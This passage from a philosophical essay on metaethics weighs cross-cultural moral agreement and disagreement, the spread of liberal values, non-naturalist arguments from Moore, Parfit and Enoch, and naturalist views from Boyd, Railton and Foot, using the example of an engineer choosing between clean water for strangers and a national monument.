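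A more basic limitation is that counting words cannot distinguish approval from disapproval. "Helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" would get the same score. So the larger study shows that people in many more societies talk about these matters, but the claim that they approve rests on the smaller one. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found a few apparent counter-examples. In one, an ethnographer reported that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers.

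### Agreement about strangers and about final goals

The seven behaviours mostly benefit people who already have some tie to one another. The codebook's entry for helping one's group includes going to war to defend it and giving its members preferential treatment. Its entry for property condemns theft "from your group at least", and Alfano and colleagues quote a description of Bedouin who took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. A monument to national honour fits the codebook, which lists promoting the unity of one's group, but the engineer's plan to bring clean water to strangers doesn't fit easily under any of the seven headings. Confidence that the strangers' water is the nobler goal must therefore rest on something other than this kind of agreement.

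*Moral Universalism*, a working paper based on nationally representative surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries, examines how far people treat strangers as they treat those close to them. It reports large variation both within and between countries, and attributes almost all of it to differences in people's moral views about how to treat people in different kinds of relationship. These findings bear more directly on the question that divides the engineer from the monument's backers than the ethnographic studies do, but they show what people think now, not what they would think if they were better informed.

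Agreement about clean water may also hide disagreement about final goals. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that goods such as health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want people to be healthy, because sick people usually have less of either. Their disagreement about the final goal may hardly show as long as most of the world lacks these goods.

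The World Values Survey offers evidence that values have diverged across societies. Between 1981 and 2022, interviewers asked about 406,000 people in 76 countries the same 40 questions, and national averages moved apart on 27 of them. The gaps grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience. The spread between countries more than doubled on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and it grew by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who chose obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Neighbouring countries became more alike, while rich Western countries drew away from the rest of the world.

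Average attitudes in two societies can move apart even when both change in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between about 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. The survey also doesn't record why people answer as they do, so it cannot show whether they disagree about ultimate values or about factual questions, such as what divorce does to children.

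### Other explanations of disagreement

Realists have several replies to Mackie's second premise. One is that people who seem to disagree about morality often disagree about facts, or live in different circumstances. Enoch points to societies that treat their dead differently because they believe different things about what happens after death. Similarly, people may defend or oppose the death penalty because of what they believe about its effects.

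Factual mistakes explain some moral disagreement but surely not all of it. Enoch asks whether a Nazi would join "the human rights community" if someone taught him that pain and humiliation affect Jews as they affect everyone else. He thinks it overwhelmingly unlikely that all moral disagreement would vanish if people got their facts right, and he advises realists not to depend on that happening.

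Enoch puts more weight on self-interest. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries ought to give away almost everything they own to relieve famine. Even if they are right, it is no mystery that almost nobody agrees, because anyone who did would have to give up most of her belongings or admit that she was behaving terribly. Mathematicians rarely have so much at stake in a theorem. Where people do have a lot at stake in a factual question, as creationists do in biology, they disagree more. He adds that it would be really surprising if people disagreed against their interests, for example if the American South had condemned slavery while the North defended it.

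In their comment on Curry and colleagues, Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment that shows the effect on a small scale. Two people worked for a joint payment, and one did three times as much work as the other. Both believed in fairness, but each thought the division that paid them more was fairer. The one who did more work favored dividing the money in proportion to the work, and the other favored dividing it equally.

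The influence of self-interest does not favour realism over its rivals, though. If morality is a bargain, as Harman believes, we should expect people to press for terms that suit them. Enoch's examples show that realists can explain the same pattern by treating interest as a source of error, which is enough to weaken Mackie's claim that his explanation is the best one. Enoch admits that the realist explanations are only sketches, but so is Mackie's explanation in terms of ways of life.

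Realists have more trouble with disagreements in which nobody appears to be missing a fact. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett studied white Americans and attributed higher rates of certain kinds of violence in the South to a "culture of honor", which permits harsh responses to small insults. They traced this culture to settlers from herding regions such as parts of Scotland, where a man with a reputation for violent revenge was less likely to lose his cattle. This is the sort of explanation Mackie had in mind. The philosopher John Doris and his colleagues argue that Northerners and Southerners might still disagree about how to respond to insults under ideal conditions, because it's hard to name any fact that either side has overlooked.

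David Brink, a realist, thinks that failing to reflect systematically on one's moral beliefs is a shortcoming, and few people on either side of a moral dispute have tried to make theirs coherent. Philosophers have tried, but utilitarians and Kantians still disagree about what makes actions right. Derek Parfit replied that people have pursued ethics without religious constraints for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement. His reply is fair but hard to test, since he doesn't say how long we should wait.

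Some realists suggest instead that the moral questions that are hardest to settle have no determinate answer. Enoch is suspicious of this. If it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, then everyone who gives a definite answer is mistaken, which leaves the realist with more error to explain. And if most important moral controversies are indeterminate, there may be few objective moral truths left.

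### The spread of liberal values

Moral codes have also changed over time, and some realists think the direction of change supports realism. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) argues that human values have become increasingly liberal over history because liberalism is objectively correct. Liberal values, in his broad sense, are roughly those that treat people as moral equals, respect them as individuals and oppose needless coercion. Typical examples of the change are the abolition of slavery and the improved position of women.

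Huemer's argument is also an inference to the best explanation. The trend toward liberalism is what one would expect if liberalism is correct and people can gradually come to see that it is. Huemer thinks that some people make moral discoveries by intuition and that most others learn from them. Evolution cannot account for the trend, because attitudes have changed within a few generations and there is no reason to think that liberal attitudes have been more successful at spreading genes. Saying that culture changed explains little, since it leaves open why so many cultures changed in the same direction.

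One objection is that we are bad judges of progress. Forethought points out that our values are products of the history we are assessing, so it is trivial that values have moved towards modern ones. People in any period could look back and see values moving towards their own. They may also overlook ways things have become worse by their own standards. For example, factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year.

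This objection bears on whether the change was an improvement. Huemer could reply that even an opponent of liberalism can observe the convergence, and that it still needs an explanation. Several explanations besides his are available.

Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread in one great wave that happened to start where it did. If China had had the industrial revolution, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. If so, many countries became liberal, but not independently. Anthropologists call a version of this difficulty Galton's problem: societies that copied a custom from one another do not count as separate pieces of evidence. Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce this problem, but nobody can draw a comparable sample of modern countries that liberalised without influencing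 each other.

The influence sometimes came through pressure or force rather than argument. Many countries gave up slavery under pressure from Britain, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war. Forethought also gives the example of the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as a defining religious practice until the United States government pressured it intensely. In 1890 the Church's president received a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People who at first only conformed, or their children, came to believe in the values they had adopted. Trade and the wish to avoid war give countries milder reasons to conform.

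Economic conditions may have favoured liberal values too, perhaps because industrial and post-industrial societies do better when they let people choose their own work and way of life. But the World Values Survey suggests that wealth is not enough. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000, yet their values moved further apart. On the questions where countries diverged most, average answers in Africa and Asia hardly changed over the four decades, while those on the other continents became more liberal. This is a problem both for a simple economic explanation and for Huemer, who needs the convergence to be pervasive.

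Groups that suffered discrimination also fought for better treatment by persuading, protesting and striking. A bargaining theory like Harman's would predict that such groups gain as they become able to withhold their cooperation, and that chickens, which cannot bargain, gain nothing. The record of factory farming fits that prediction well. The campaign against the slave trade fits the theory less well, because many of the British campaigners had never been slaves and had little to gain.

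Some of those campaigners probably changed their minds by reasoning. People who already believe it is wrong to treat others arbitrarily can notice that they are doing so, as in Harman's example of the society that believes a myth about its slaves. An anti-realist can accept that such reasoning removes inconsistencies, because it requires only values people already hold, not a stance-independent truth for them to discover. If people with very different starting points all reasoned their way to liberalism, the result would be objective in Hopster's sense, though not necessarily in the realist's.

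None of these explanations rules out Huemer's. The arguments against slavery may have persuaded people partly because they were sound. But his inference works only if moral truth explains something that the other explanations don't, and so far it is hard to identify such a thing. The strongest evidence for his view would be if societies with little contact and different levels of wealth independently adopted liberal values against the interests of their most powerful members.

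### Which inferences go through

Agreement between societies doesn't establish realism. Every society has to raise children and settle quarrels, and one that condemned helping family or keeping promises would have trouble lasting. Curry and colleagues explain the shared values by the benefits of cooperation, without mentioning moral truth. A naturalist realist can accept this explanation, because she may think those benefits are what make cooperation good. Wong and many constructivists can accept it too. This agreement does count against the claim that moral codes vary without limit, but few careful relativists need that claim.

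Disagreement doesn't establish anti-realism either. Anti-realists have to show that much of it is radical, meaning that it would persist under ideal conditions. Nobody has yet shown this, partly because philosophers dispute what those conditions would be. The argument would also seem to apply to realism itself. Philosophers disagree about realism apparently as stubbornly as anyone disagrees about abortion, yet anti-realists presumably don't conclude that there is no truth about whether realism is correct. Enoch notes that Mackie was reluctant to explain moral diversity by widespread moral error, but was willing to say that most people are wrong about the nature of morality.

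Disagreement better supports a more modest conclusion about what people know. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that your belief does not amount to knowledge if somebody denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. You can apply this principle whether or not you think there are stance-independent moral truths. It is controversial, because some philosophers think a person may reasonably keep their view when someone equally capable disagrees. But most people would accept that such disagreement should at least make them less confident.

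How much less sure the engineer should be depends on the belief. McGrath applies her principle to disputes on which informed opinion is fairly evenly divided, and hardly anyone denies that pain is bad. So the engineer has little reason to doubt that it is bad for the strangers to be ill. She should be less sure about how much people ought to give up for strangers, since thoughtful people disagree about that, and some answers would require most of them, including the engineer, to give up much more than other answers would.

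## Goals grounded in irreducible facts about value

A doctor could describe a case of cholera completely, including the cramps and the fear, without writing that it was bad. Non-naturalists think its badness is a further fact that can't be reduced to any natural fact. They agree that the engineer's pipes are worth building *because* they prevent disease, but deny that being worth building is the same thing as preventing disease or having any other natural property.

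Philosophers have struggled to explain what makes a property natural. G. E. Moore, the most influential non-naturalist, once suggested that natural properties are those that can exist in time by themselves. He gave this up after C. D. Broad pointed out that it is unclear how a penny's brownness could exist in time by itself. One common test is whether a property figures in scientific explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* points out that being irreducible is not enough to make a property non-natural, because the basic properties of physics are irreducible too.

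### Moore's open question

Moore gave his famous argument in 1903, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica*. He considers the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". Someone who wishes she cared more about strangers desires to desire their health. She can still ask whether it is good that she does. On the proposed definition, she would be asking whether she desires to desire to desire to desire their health, and Moore thought it obvious that nobody has anything so complicated in mind. The general argument goes:

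1. Whatever natural property someone proposes as the meaning of "good", a person who understands the words can grant that a thing has that property and still ask whether it is good.
2. If "good" meant having that property, the question would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.
3. So "good" does not mean having any natural property.
4. So goodness is not a natural property.

Moore allowed that everything pleasant might turn out to be good. His point was that this would be a discovery about two different things.

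A naturalist who believes she has found the right definition will deny that the question is really open, so premise 1 seems to assume what Moore wanted to prove. A more careful version of the argument is that such questions *seem* open to competent speakers, and the simplest explanation is that they are open. But people follow rules of grammar that they would not recognise if they saw them written down, and they might also use "good" correctly without recognising its correct definition.

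The standard reply is that 4 does not follow from 3. Before modern chemistry, a person could know what "water" meant and still wonder whether water was H₂O. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, but chemists discovered that they refer to the same substance. Goodness could likewise be a natural property even if no definition reveals it.

This reply blocks Moore's inference but doesn't show that goodness *is* a natural property. Expressivists instead say the question stays open because a person can admit that something is pleasant without having decided to approve of it. McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, reports that the most influential modern defences of Moore rely on the related point that naturalists have difficulty explaining the role ethical concepts play when people decide what to do.

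### Parfit on reasons

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that reasons are irreducible. By a reason he meant a fact that counts in favour of doing something, and he thought nobody could explain "counts in favour" in other terms. He imagines that you are on the top floor of a burning hotel, terrified of heights, and will die unless you jump into a canal. You might think that you have decisive reasons to jump and would be making a terrible mistake if you didn't. Some naturalists hold that having these reasons consists in the fact that jumping would fulfil your informed desires. Parfit replied that this fact is only about what jumping would cause and what you want, and that it is different from the fact that you *should* jump, even if the two always go together.

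Parfit also rejected the comparison with scientific discoveries, such as the discovery that water is H2O. He used the example of heat, which people already thought of as whatever property melts things and makes us feel hot. That idea left a gap, because it didn't specify which property this was, and physicists could fill the gap with molecular motion. Parfit thought the idea of a reason has no such gap.

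Parfit added that if being right and maximising happiness were the same property, utilitarians who say that maximising happiness is right would be saying nothing substantive. Naturalists can reply that people learned something new when they discovered that heat is molecular motion. Parfit thought this discovery was informative only because it related different properties, such as having certain effects and consisting of moving molecules. A naturalist could say something similar about goodness if she can describe its role without using evaluative words. Parfit was sure that she could not, because he thought normative facts and natural facts were as different as sonnets and rivers. People who don't share this conviction will probably find his argument less persuasive.

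Parfit believed that nothing would matter without such reasons, but he thought claims about them could be true without any special part of reality making them true. Wodak (2016), in *Why realists must reject normative quietism*, classes this view as a form of "quietism" and argues that if quietism were true, we could create reasons from nothing. That would be a problem for realists, who think we discover reasons.

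### Enoch's argument from deliberation

David Enoch argues that we are entitled to believe in irreducible facts about what we ought to do, even though they add to what we must take to exist. He models his argument on one about mathematics. Physicists cannot do without numbers, and many philosophers think this justifies believing that numbers exist. Harman had pointed out that the case for values seems weaker. The best explanation of a physicist's belief that a proton has just crossed a cloud chamber usually includes the proton, but a person's upbringing and psychology seem enough to explain her moral beliefs. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007), Enoch concedes that irreducible truths about what to do are not needed to explain anything, but he thinks we cannot deliberate without them.

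McPherson and Plunkett, in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, set out the argument in six steps. It relies on two technical ideas. A project is *non-optional* if it would be irrational to give it up. A project *needs* something if, without it, we would have less reason to engage in the project at all. Scientists have to sleep, for example, but science doesn't need sleep in this sense, because a shortage of sleep would not make science less worth doing. In simpler words, the steps are:

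1. If a non-optional project needs us to trust some way of forming beliefs, then we are justified in trusting it, even without independent evidence that it is reliable.
2. Deliberating about what to do is non-optional.
3. Deliberation needs us to trust the commitments we make in deliberating.
4. So we are justified in trusting those commitments.
5. When we deliberate, we commit ourselves to irreducible facts about what to do, which do not depend on our psychology.
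6. So we are justified in believing in such facts, unless we find strong enough evidence against them.

Premise 1 is meant to explain why we may trust our basic ways of forming beliefs. We trust a DNA test because we have evidence that such tests work. But we also trust memory and inference to the best explanation, and it is hard to find evidence that they are reliable without using them. Enoch's answer is that we need them for projects we cannot rationally abandon.

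Premise 5 fits how deliberation feels. When the engineer compares the pipes with the monument, she seems to be looking for an answer she could get wrong, unlike someone picking one of two identical tins.

McPherson and Plunkett mainly object to premise 1. They imagine Hallie, who believes that in the shower she sounds exactly like Journey's singer, Steve Perry. Her friends have told her otherwise, and she could find out by listening. Then a demon tells her that it will torture every sentient being if she gives up this belief. She now has an overwhelming practical reason to keep the belief, but no evidence that it is true. McPherson and Plunkett argue that the standards for justified belief exist because of some connection with truth, and that being indispensable for deliberation provides no such connection.

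Enoch can reply that deliberation does not require Hallie's belief, and he can fairly ask his critics to explain why anyone may trust memory. But it seems possible that creatures like us cannot deliberate without believing something false. For instance, people may be unable to deliberate without assuming that their choice is not already determined, and that assumption may be false. Kelley tries to repair the argument in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, suggesting that creatures like us need to believe in irreducible normative facts to inquire successfully, not just to deliberate.

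Premise 5 is also doubtful. The engineer might be trying to find out what she would care about most after careful reflection, which she could also get wrong. Enoch also faces a dilemma he has used against other philosophers. The more he builds into the idea of deliberation, the less plausible it is that giving up deliberation would be irrational.

### Mackie's argument from strangeness

Mackie, the error theorist, agreed with non-naturalists that ordinary moral thought is about non-natural values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that anyone who recognised an objective value would be motivated by it, so such values would have to act directly on the will. He held that nothing else we know of has this power, and that such a power fits badly with what science has found about the world. He concluded that we should not believe in objective values.

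A non-naturalist can deny that recognizing a value necessarily motivates people. Some people seem to know what is right and not care, and a schoolyard bully may enjoy an act because it is cruel. The philosopher Michael Smith makes the weaker claim that people who judge that they must do something will be motivated to do it unless they are irrational. Non-naturalists still need to explain why it would be irrational to notice a non-natural fact and remain unmoved.

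Even after this reply, many people find it strange that a fact could give a person a reason to act regardless of what she wants. The best response is that reasons for belief seem to work the same way. Suppose a doctor who owns shares in a water company sees strong evidence that the company's water is spreading cholera. He has a reason to believe that it is, however much he would prefer not to. Mackie presumably thought his readers had reasons of this sort to accept his conclusion, but they have none if all such reasons are too strange to exist.

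An error theorist could accept this result. He could say that the evidence makes a conclusion probable, and that people who want true beliefs will follow it, without adding that anybody *ought* to. This way of rejecting objective value is consistent but hard to accept, because it implies that the doctor who ignores the evidence violates no standard that binds him whether or not he cares about the truth.

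Non-naturalists also compare values to numbers. Nobody has bumped into the number seven, and it doesn't seem to cause anything, but it is prime whatever anyone thinks. The philosopher Paul Horwich replies that mathematical beliefs earn their place through their role in science and that moral beliefs have no such support. Justin Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, answers that modern physics provides no useful line between mathematical and physical things, so Horwich cannot say which mathematics science supports. Even so, the comparison helps with only half of the problem. It makes it less odd that there should be truths about things without causes or effects. But seven's being prime doesn't give anyone a reason to act, so the comparison does not explain the authority of values. (It also does not explain how evolved animals could come to know about them.)

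### Why value cannot vary on its own

Suppose two villages are alike in every natural respect, including their wells, their sick children, their histories and any promises people have made to them. If it is worth bringing clean water to one, it is worth bringing it to the other. Someone who disagreed, but admitted he could name no other difference between the villages, would seem not to understand what he was saying. Philosophers call this relation *supervenience*, meaning that two things cannot differ in value without also differing in some natural respect.

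Naturalists can easily explain why projects that are alike in every natural respect must have the same value. If a project's value consists in the suffering it prevents, such projects have the same value because they prevent the same suffering. Non-naturalists believe that value is something over and above the natural facts, but also that it cannot vary while those facts stay the same. In *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, McPherson argues that non-naturalists must accept this as a brute necessity, meaning one with no explanation, and that this counts against their view.

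One reply is that the basic truths about value are necessary, like those of mathematics. If suffering is bad in every possible world, then two situations with the same suffering are equally bad in that respect. But this leaves open why suffering *has* to be bad if its badness is a separate property. Non-naturalists can rightly say that all explanations end somewhere, but their opponents leave one fewer thing unexplained.

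Gideon Rosen, who is sympathetic to non-naturalism, suggests denying that the basic truths about value are necessary. On his view, they could have been different, though not in any way that matters to moral practice. There could then be a world physically identical to ours in which it was not worth curing cholera. I find it hard to imagine how that world would differ from ours.

Some theists would say that God connects value with the natural facts, perhaps by commanding us to relieve suffering. Socrates raises a problem for such views in Plato's *Euthyphro*. If God commands us to relieve suffering because it is good, then it is good independently of the command. If it is good only because God commands it, then it is unclear why the command has any authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the power to punish does not by itself make a command legitimate, and that, at least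 in general, having made something doesn't either. Some theists answer that goodness is God's own nature, so his commands are not arbitrary. They then need to explain what makes that nature good, which is much like the question God was supposed to settle. Moore's argument also applies to these views, because a person can ask whether what God commands is good.

### Rival values

Even if there are irreducible facts about value, there might be too many of them. Clarke-Doane's *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* starts with an example from geometry. Given a line and a point outside that line, Euclidean geometry allows exactly one parallel through the point, while hyperbolic geometry allows many. Mathematicians do not ask which geometry is true, because each correctly describes its own kind of space. Some philosophers, called pluralists, extend this to all of mathematics and hold that every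 coherent theory is true of something. Their view is attractive because it explains how mathematicians manage to be right about things they cannot observe, since a theory would only have to be coherent to be true of something.

Suppose value includes two properties, which Clarke-Doane calls ought1 and ought2, that are equally real and independent of our attitudes. The engineer ought1 to build the pipes and ought2 to build the monument. In geometry, once we know that both kinds of space exist, no dispute remains. But the engineer has only one career, and knowing about both properties doesn't settle what to do with it. Clarke-Doane concludes that facts about value cannot settle practical questions. He calls this a new open question argument, after Moore, who found a gap between natural facts and what is good. Clarke-Doane's gap is between what we ought to do and what to do.

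The obvious response is that the engineer wanted to know what she *ought* to do, and now she knows, so it doesn't matter to her that some other property exists. *The Normative Pluriverse* (Eklund 2020) gives the example of ought+, which is like ought except that nobody ought+ to help someone cross the street on a Thursday. If properties are as plentiful as many philosophers think, ought+ exists, but it gives nobody a reason to hesitate to help on a Thursday.

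Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, grants that we ought to be guided by what we ought to do, but he points out that we also ought-twin to be guided by what we ought-twin to do, where ought-twin is a rival property. He also does not think that being more fundamental in the structure of reality would make our values better. If one community's word "tasty" picked out a more fundamental property than another's, the first community would not have better taste as a result.

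Eklund asks what it would mean for a fact to settle what to do. If it means that knowing the fact guarantees motivation, then many realists already agree that facts about value don't do this. If it means that the fact can be the last conclusion a person reaches before acting, then "I ought to build the pipes" can be that conclusion. The engineer still has to decide to act on it because deciding is something a person does, not because she lacks information. The philosopher Sarah McGrath makes a related point about belief, that facts about what will happen surely settle what to expect. Clarke-Doane denies even this, since someone could still ask whether to expect it. But if no fact can settle anything in his sense, this is not a special weakness of facts about value.

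Eklund thinks the challenge has a better version. He imagines a community that uses the words "good" and "ought" just as we do when deciding how to act, but to refer to different properties. Suppose that in their sense, one "ought" to favour monuments. Their claims about what they "ought" to do are all true in that sense, as ours are in our sense. It seems there should be a further question about which concepts to use, but nobody can state it neutrally. If the engineer asks which concepts she *ought* to use, she is already using ours, and if she asks only which concepts have certain descriptive features, she is asking a different question.

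This would disappoint a realist who hoped that reality itself favoured one way of living. It would not refute realism, since our claims about what we ought to do would still be true whatever anyone thought. Eklund doesn't claim to have shown that such a community is possible. A realist can argue that any word used as we use "ought" in deciding what to do must refer to the same property. If the challenge works, it seems to apply equally to anti-realists who believe that practical questions have uniquely correct answers.

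I think Clarke-Doane's version fails, while Eklund's succeeds only if there could be rival values that play the same role. Non-naturalists therefore need to believe that there could be no such rivals, as well as that some values are stance-independent. They also have to give up the pluralists' easy explanation of how we know about value, because if there is only one set of values for our beliefs to describe, those beliefs could be wrong.

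### How the engineer could be wrong

If non-naturalists are right, the engineer could devote her life to the monument, endorse that choice after long reflection, win her whole society's admiration and still be mistaken. On Harman's view, a new agreement could change what she ought to do, whereas non-naturalists deny that any agreement could make the monument the better goal if it wasn't already.

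But a person can accept non-naturalism and believe that national glory has irreducible value. To decide between the two goals, the engineer still has to consider what each would do for people, how much that matters and whether anything else matters more.

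## Goals grounded in wellbeing, experience or human nature

Naturalists think that some facts about what the pipes and the monument would do for people are facts about value, so the engineer need not look for a further, non-natural fact. Moore's open question argument does not rule this out, but naturalists have to say which natural property goodness is. Some identify it with the satisfaction of human needs, while others base it on the human way of life or on how pleasure and pain feel.

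### Goods that support one another

The philosopher Richard Boyd compares goodness to health in his 1988 essay *How to Be a Moral Realist*. Healthy people tend to sleep well, digest their food and recover quickly from injuries. None of these defines health, but they usually occur together because each helps to sustain the others. Some people are neither clearly healthy nor clearly ill, and doctors could remove this vagueness only by defining health artificially. Boyd calls such properties homeostatic clusters, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps itself stable.

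On his view, goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs. Besides their physical needs, people probably need friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, and some art and intellectual life. These goods support one another when people pursue them in moderation. For example, a girl who doesn't have cholera can go to school, and what she learns may help her keep her own children healthy. Mutual respect, democracy and access to education help hold the cluster together. An action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens conditions like these that unite them.

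The goods can still conflict. Boyd compares morality to designing cars, where comfort, economy and performance compete. A good designer balances them and looks for inventions that improve all three at once.

Which needs matter most and what holds the cluster together are empirical questions, and Boyd thinks people have learned some of the answers from history. They could not have understood what democracy does for human needs before anyone had tried it, and he thinks the first limited democracies then helped them see what was so wrong with slavery.

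Boyd admits that this is optimistic. Perhaps human goods do not form one stable cluster. There might be two stable ways of life, each of which must neglect goods that the other secures, and each might raise its members to feel most strongly the needs it serves best. The traditions that Wong contrasts, one prizing community and the other individual autonomy, could be an example. Boyd says that such a discovery would refute moral realism as people ordinarily understand it, although there would still be facts about how well each way of life met its members' needs.

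Boyd also accepts that somebody could know what is good and have no reason to pursue it. He thinks most people who are indifferent to others have a flawed moral understanding, because sympathy both shows us how other people are faring and makes us care. But a con artist might understand his victims very well without sympathy. If the engineer feels nothing for the strangers, Boyd can tell her that the pipes are good and that her moral understanding is probably flawed, but he can't guarantee that she has a reason to build them.

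### Learning from neglected interests

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, defends a similar view, starting with the example of Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who has an upset stomach and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about himself and his situation and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are in Lonnie's *objective interest*. This is true because of the state of Lonnie's body and surroundings, which Lonnie-Plus's advice merely reflects.

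Lonnie can discover his interests without understanding them. He buys a bottle of 7-Up because he recognises the sign. He feels better after drinking it and buys more. After several trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad.

Railton thinks societies can learn in a similar way. He defines the right action as the one that would be rational if everyone's objective interests counted equally. When a society neglects a group's interests, the group's members may become alienated and lose respect for authority, even while everyone, including them, still believes the society is just. If they can organise, they will press for rules that take more account of their interests. His examples include rebellions against feudalism and campaigns for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining.

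He does not think this makes progress inevitable. Plantation slavery in the Americas began late in history and lasted hundreds of years. Children and future generations cannot organise, so they have to rely on other people who identify with them.

This explanation is an alternative to Huemer's account of the spread of liberal values and doesn't rely on moral intuition. But Harman's bargaining theory predicts many of the same events. Railton adds that these changes bring a society closer to what is right, though this follows from his definition of rightness and not from the history. A nationalist who defined rightness as whatever makes the nation strong could likewise say that countries learn what is right by losing wars. Railton acknowledges that his argument presupposes a particular moral theory.

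Railton's view is also close to subjectivism. He says that human value "exists only because humans do" but is as objective as a stone, because it doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But a person's objective interests depend partly on what that person is disposed to want, and he concedes that some people may need repulsive things in order to flourish. On this view, if a fully informed version of a patriot would still want him to live for national glory, then glory is good for that patriot.

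### Moral Twin Earth

Boyd has to explain why "good" refers to his cluster and not to something else. He answers that a word refers to a property if causal connections between the two tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of the property. People can therefore talk about goodness for centuries while holding badly mistaken theories of it, just as physicists before Einstein talked about mass while holding a mistaken theory of it.

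The best-known objection to this adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water", and most philosophers agree that their word refers to XYZ. If a visitor from Earth said "that isn't water", he would not contradict them.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons applied the idea to morality in several papers, including *Troubles on moral twin earth* (1992). The version in Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* has two planets whose inhabitants use "good" in the same way when they deliberate, praise and blame. On Earth, the property that regulates their use of the word is maximising happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, it is passing Immanuel Kant's test of whether one could will that everybody act on the same principle. Suppose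 an Earthling says it is good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a Twin Earthling says it is not. Surely they disagree, but Boyd's theory seems to imply that they are talking about different properties, like the two peoples who say "water".

Väyrynen replies that Boyd allows a word to refer to goodness only if its users have some ability to find out about goodness. If the two peoples would converge with further reasoning, they were probably discussing the same property. If they would never converge, even without bias, they must differ in their starting beliefs, in their methods or in what they use the word for, and it is no longer obvious that they mean the same thing by it. The first half of this reply is convincing, but the second is less so, because two peoples who use "good" to decide whether to kill someone still seem to disagree, however differently they reason.

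In *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), Merli suggests that the two peoples can disagree about what they ought to do, all things considered, even if their moral words refer to different properties. He proposes an expressivist account of this "ought". That preserves the disagreement, but it means expressivists are right about the question the engineer most wants to answer.

Other defenders of Boyd doubt that anyone can reliably judge whether speakers of imaginary languages disagree. Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* avoids this issue by describing a single astronaut, who wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. He is sure it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. Then a nurse tells him that he comes from a planet where total happiness regulates moral language, and that the crash has probably scrambled his moral judgement. If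 he had learned in the same way that XYZ regulated his word "water", he would conclude that water is XYZ, but he would hardly conclude from the nurse's report that he may push the man.

Sinhababu also objects that racism and sexism would not become right even if they turned out to be the strongest influences on the word "right" over the whole of history. Boyd could answer that such influences are distortions, as he says of the divine right of kings. That doctrine served the aristocracy, but it could persuade other people only because talk of rights was often connected with their real needs. This may show that the history Sinhababu imagines is unlikely, but the objection requires only that it be possible.

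Moral Twin Earth is a problem for a theory of what words refer to, and a naturalist could give up that theory and still identify goodness with the satisfaction of needs. She could also accept that the two peoples are talking about different things. According to Clarke-Doane, Timothy Williamson argues in *Good as Usual* (2025) that both peoples might then be stating truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. But someone who knew both sets of truths would still have to choose between them, and rival values raise the same difficulty for non-naturalists.

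### The human form of life

The British philosopher Philippa Foot based goodness on the nature of each kind of living thing. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she points out that an oak needs deep, sturdy roots, so an oak with feeble roots is defective whether or not anybody minds. The standard comes from how oaks live. Similarly, a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join in the hunt has something wrong with it.

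Foot thought that we judge human character in the same way. People depend on one another for far longer and in more complicated ways than wolves do, and they cannot manage without trust. She gives the example of an anthropologist who promised never to photograph his servant, who had made this a condition of working for him. When the anthropologist found the servant asleep, he could have taken the picture without being caught and probably without doing any harm, but he kept his promise. Foot's explanation is that people need to rely on one another even in cases like this. This is also her answer to the ring of Gyges, since she thinks a man who keeps his word only when others can see him is defective as a human being.

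One objection is that natural behaviour can be vicious. Male lions often kill the cubs when they take over a pride, and this is normal for lions. If violence towards outsiders similarly helped early humans, Foot's account seems to imply that a gentle person is defective, like the lazy wolf.

Foot replies that a description of a form of life concerns what members of the species need in order to live well, not what they commonly do or what natural selection favoured. Human beings need more than to survive and have children, and she did not think that choosing to remain childless makes someone defective. This answers the crude form of the objection, but Foot still has to say which human lives go well without assuming the morality she wants to explain. A band of raiders may be loyal, brave and contented. If she says that they are not flourishing because they treat their victims unjustly, she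 is relying on a judgement about justice rather than on facts about the species.

The philosopher John McDowell raised another objection by imagining a wolf that acquires the ability to reason. This wolf can see that wolves need to hunt together and still ask why he should join them. Foot answered that reasoning well is part of being a good human, so a person who sees no reason to keep a promise is already reasoning badly. Her answer is consistent but unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that he should care about being a good human.

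### What pain feels like

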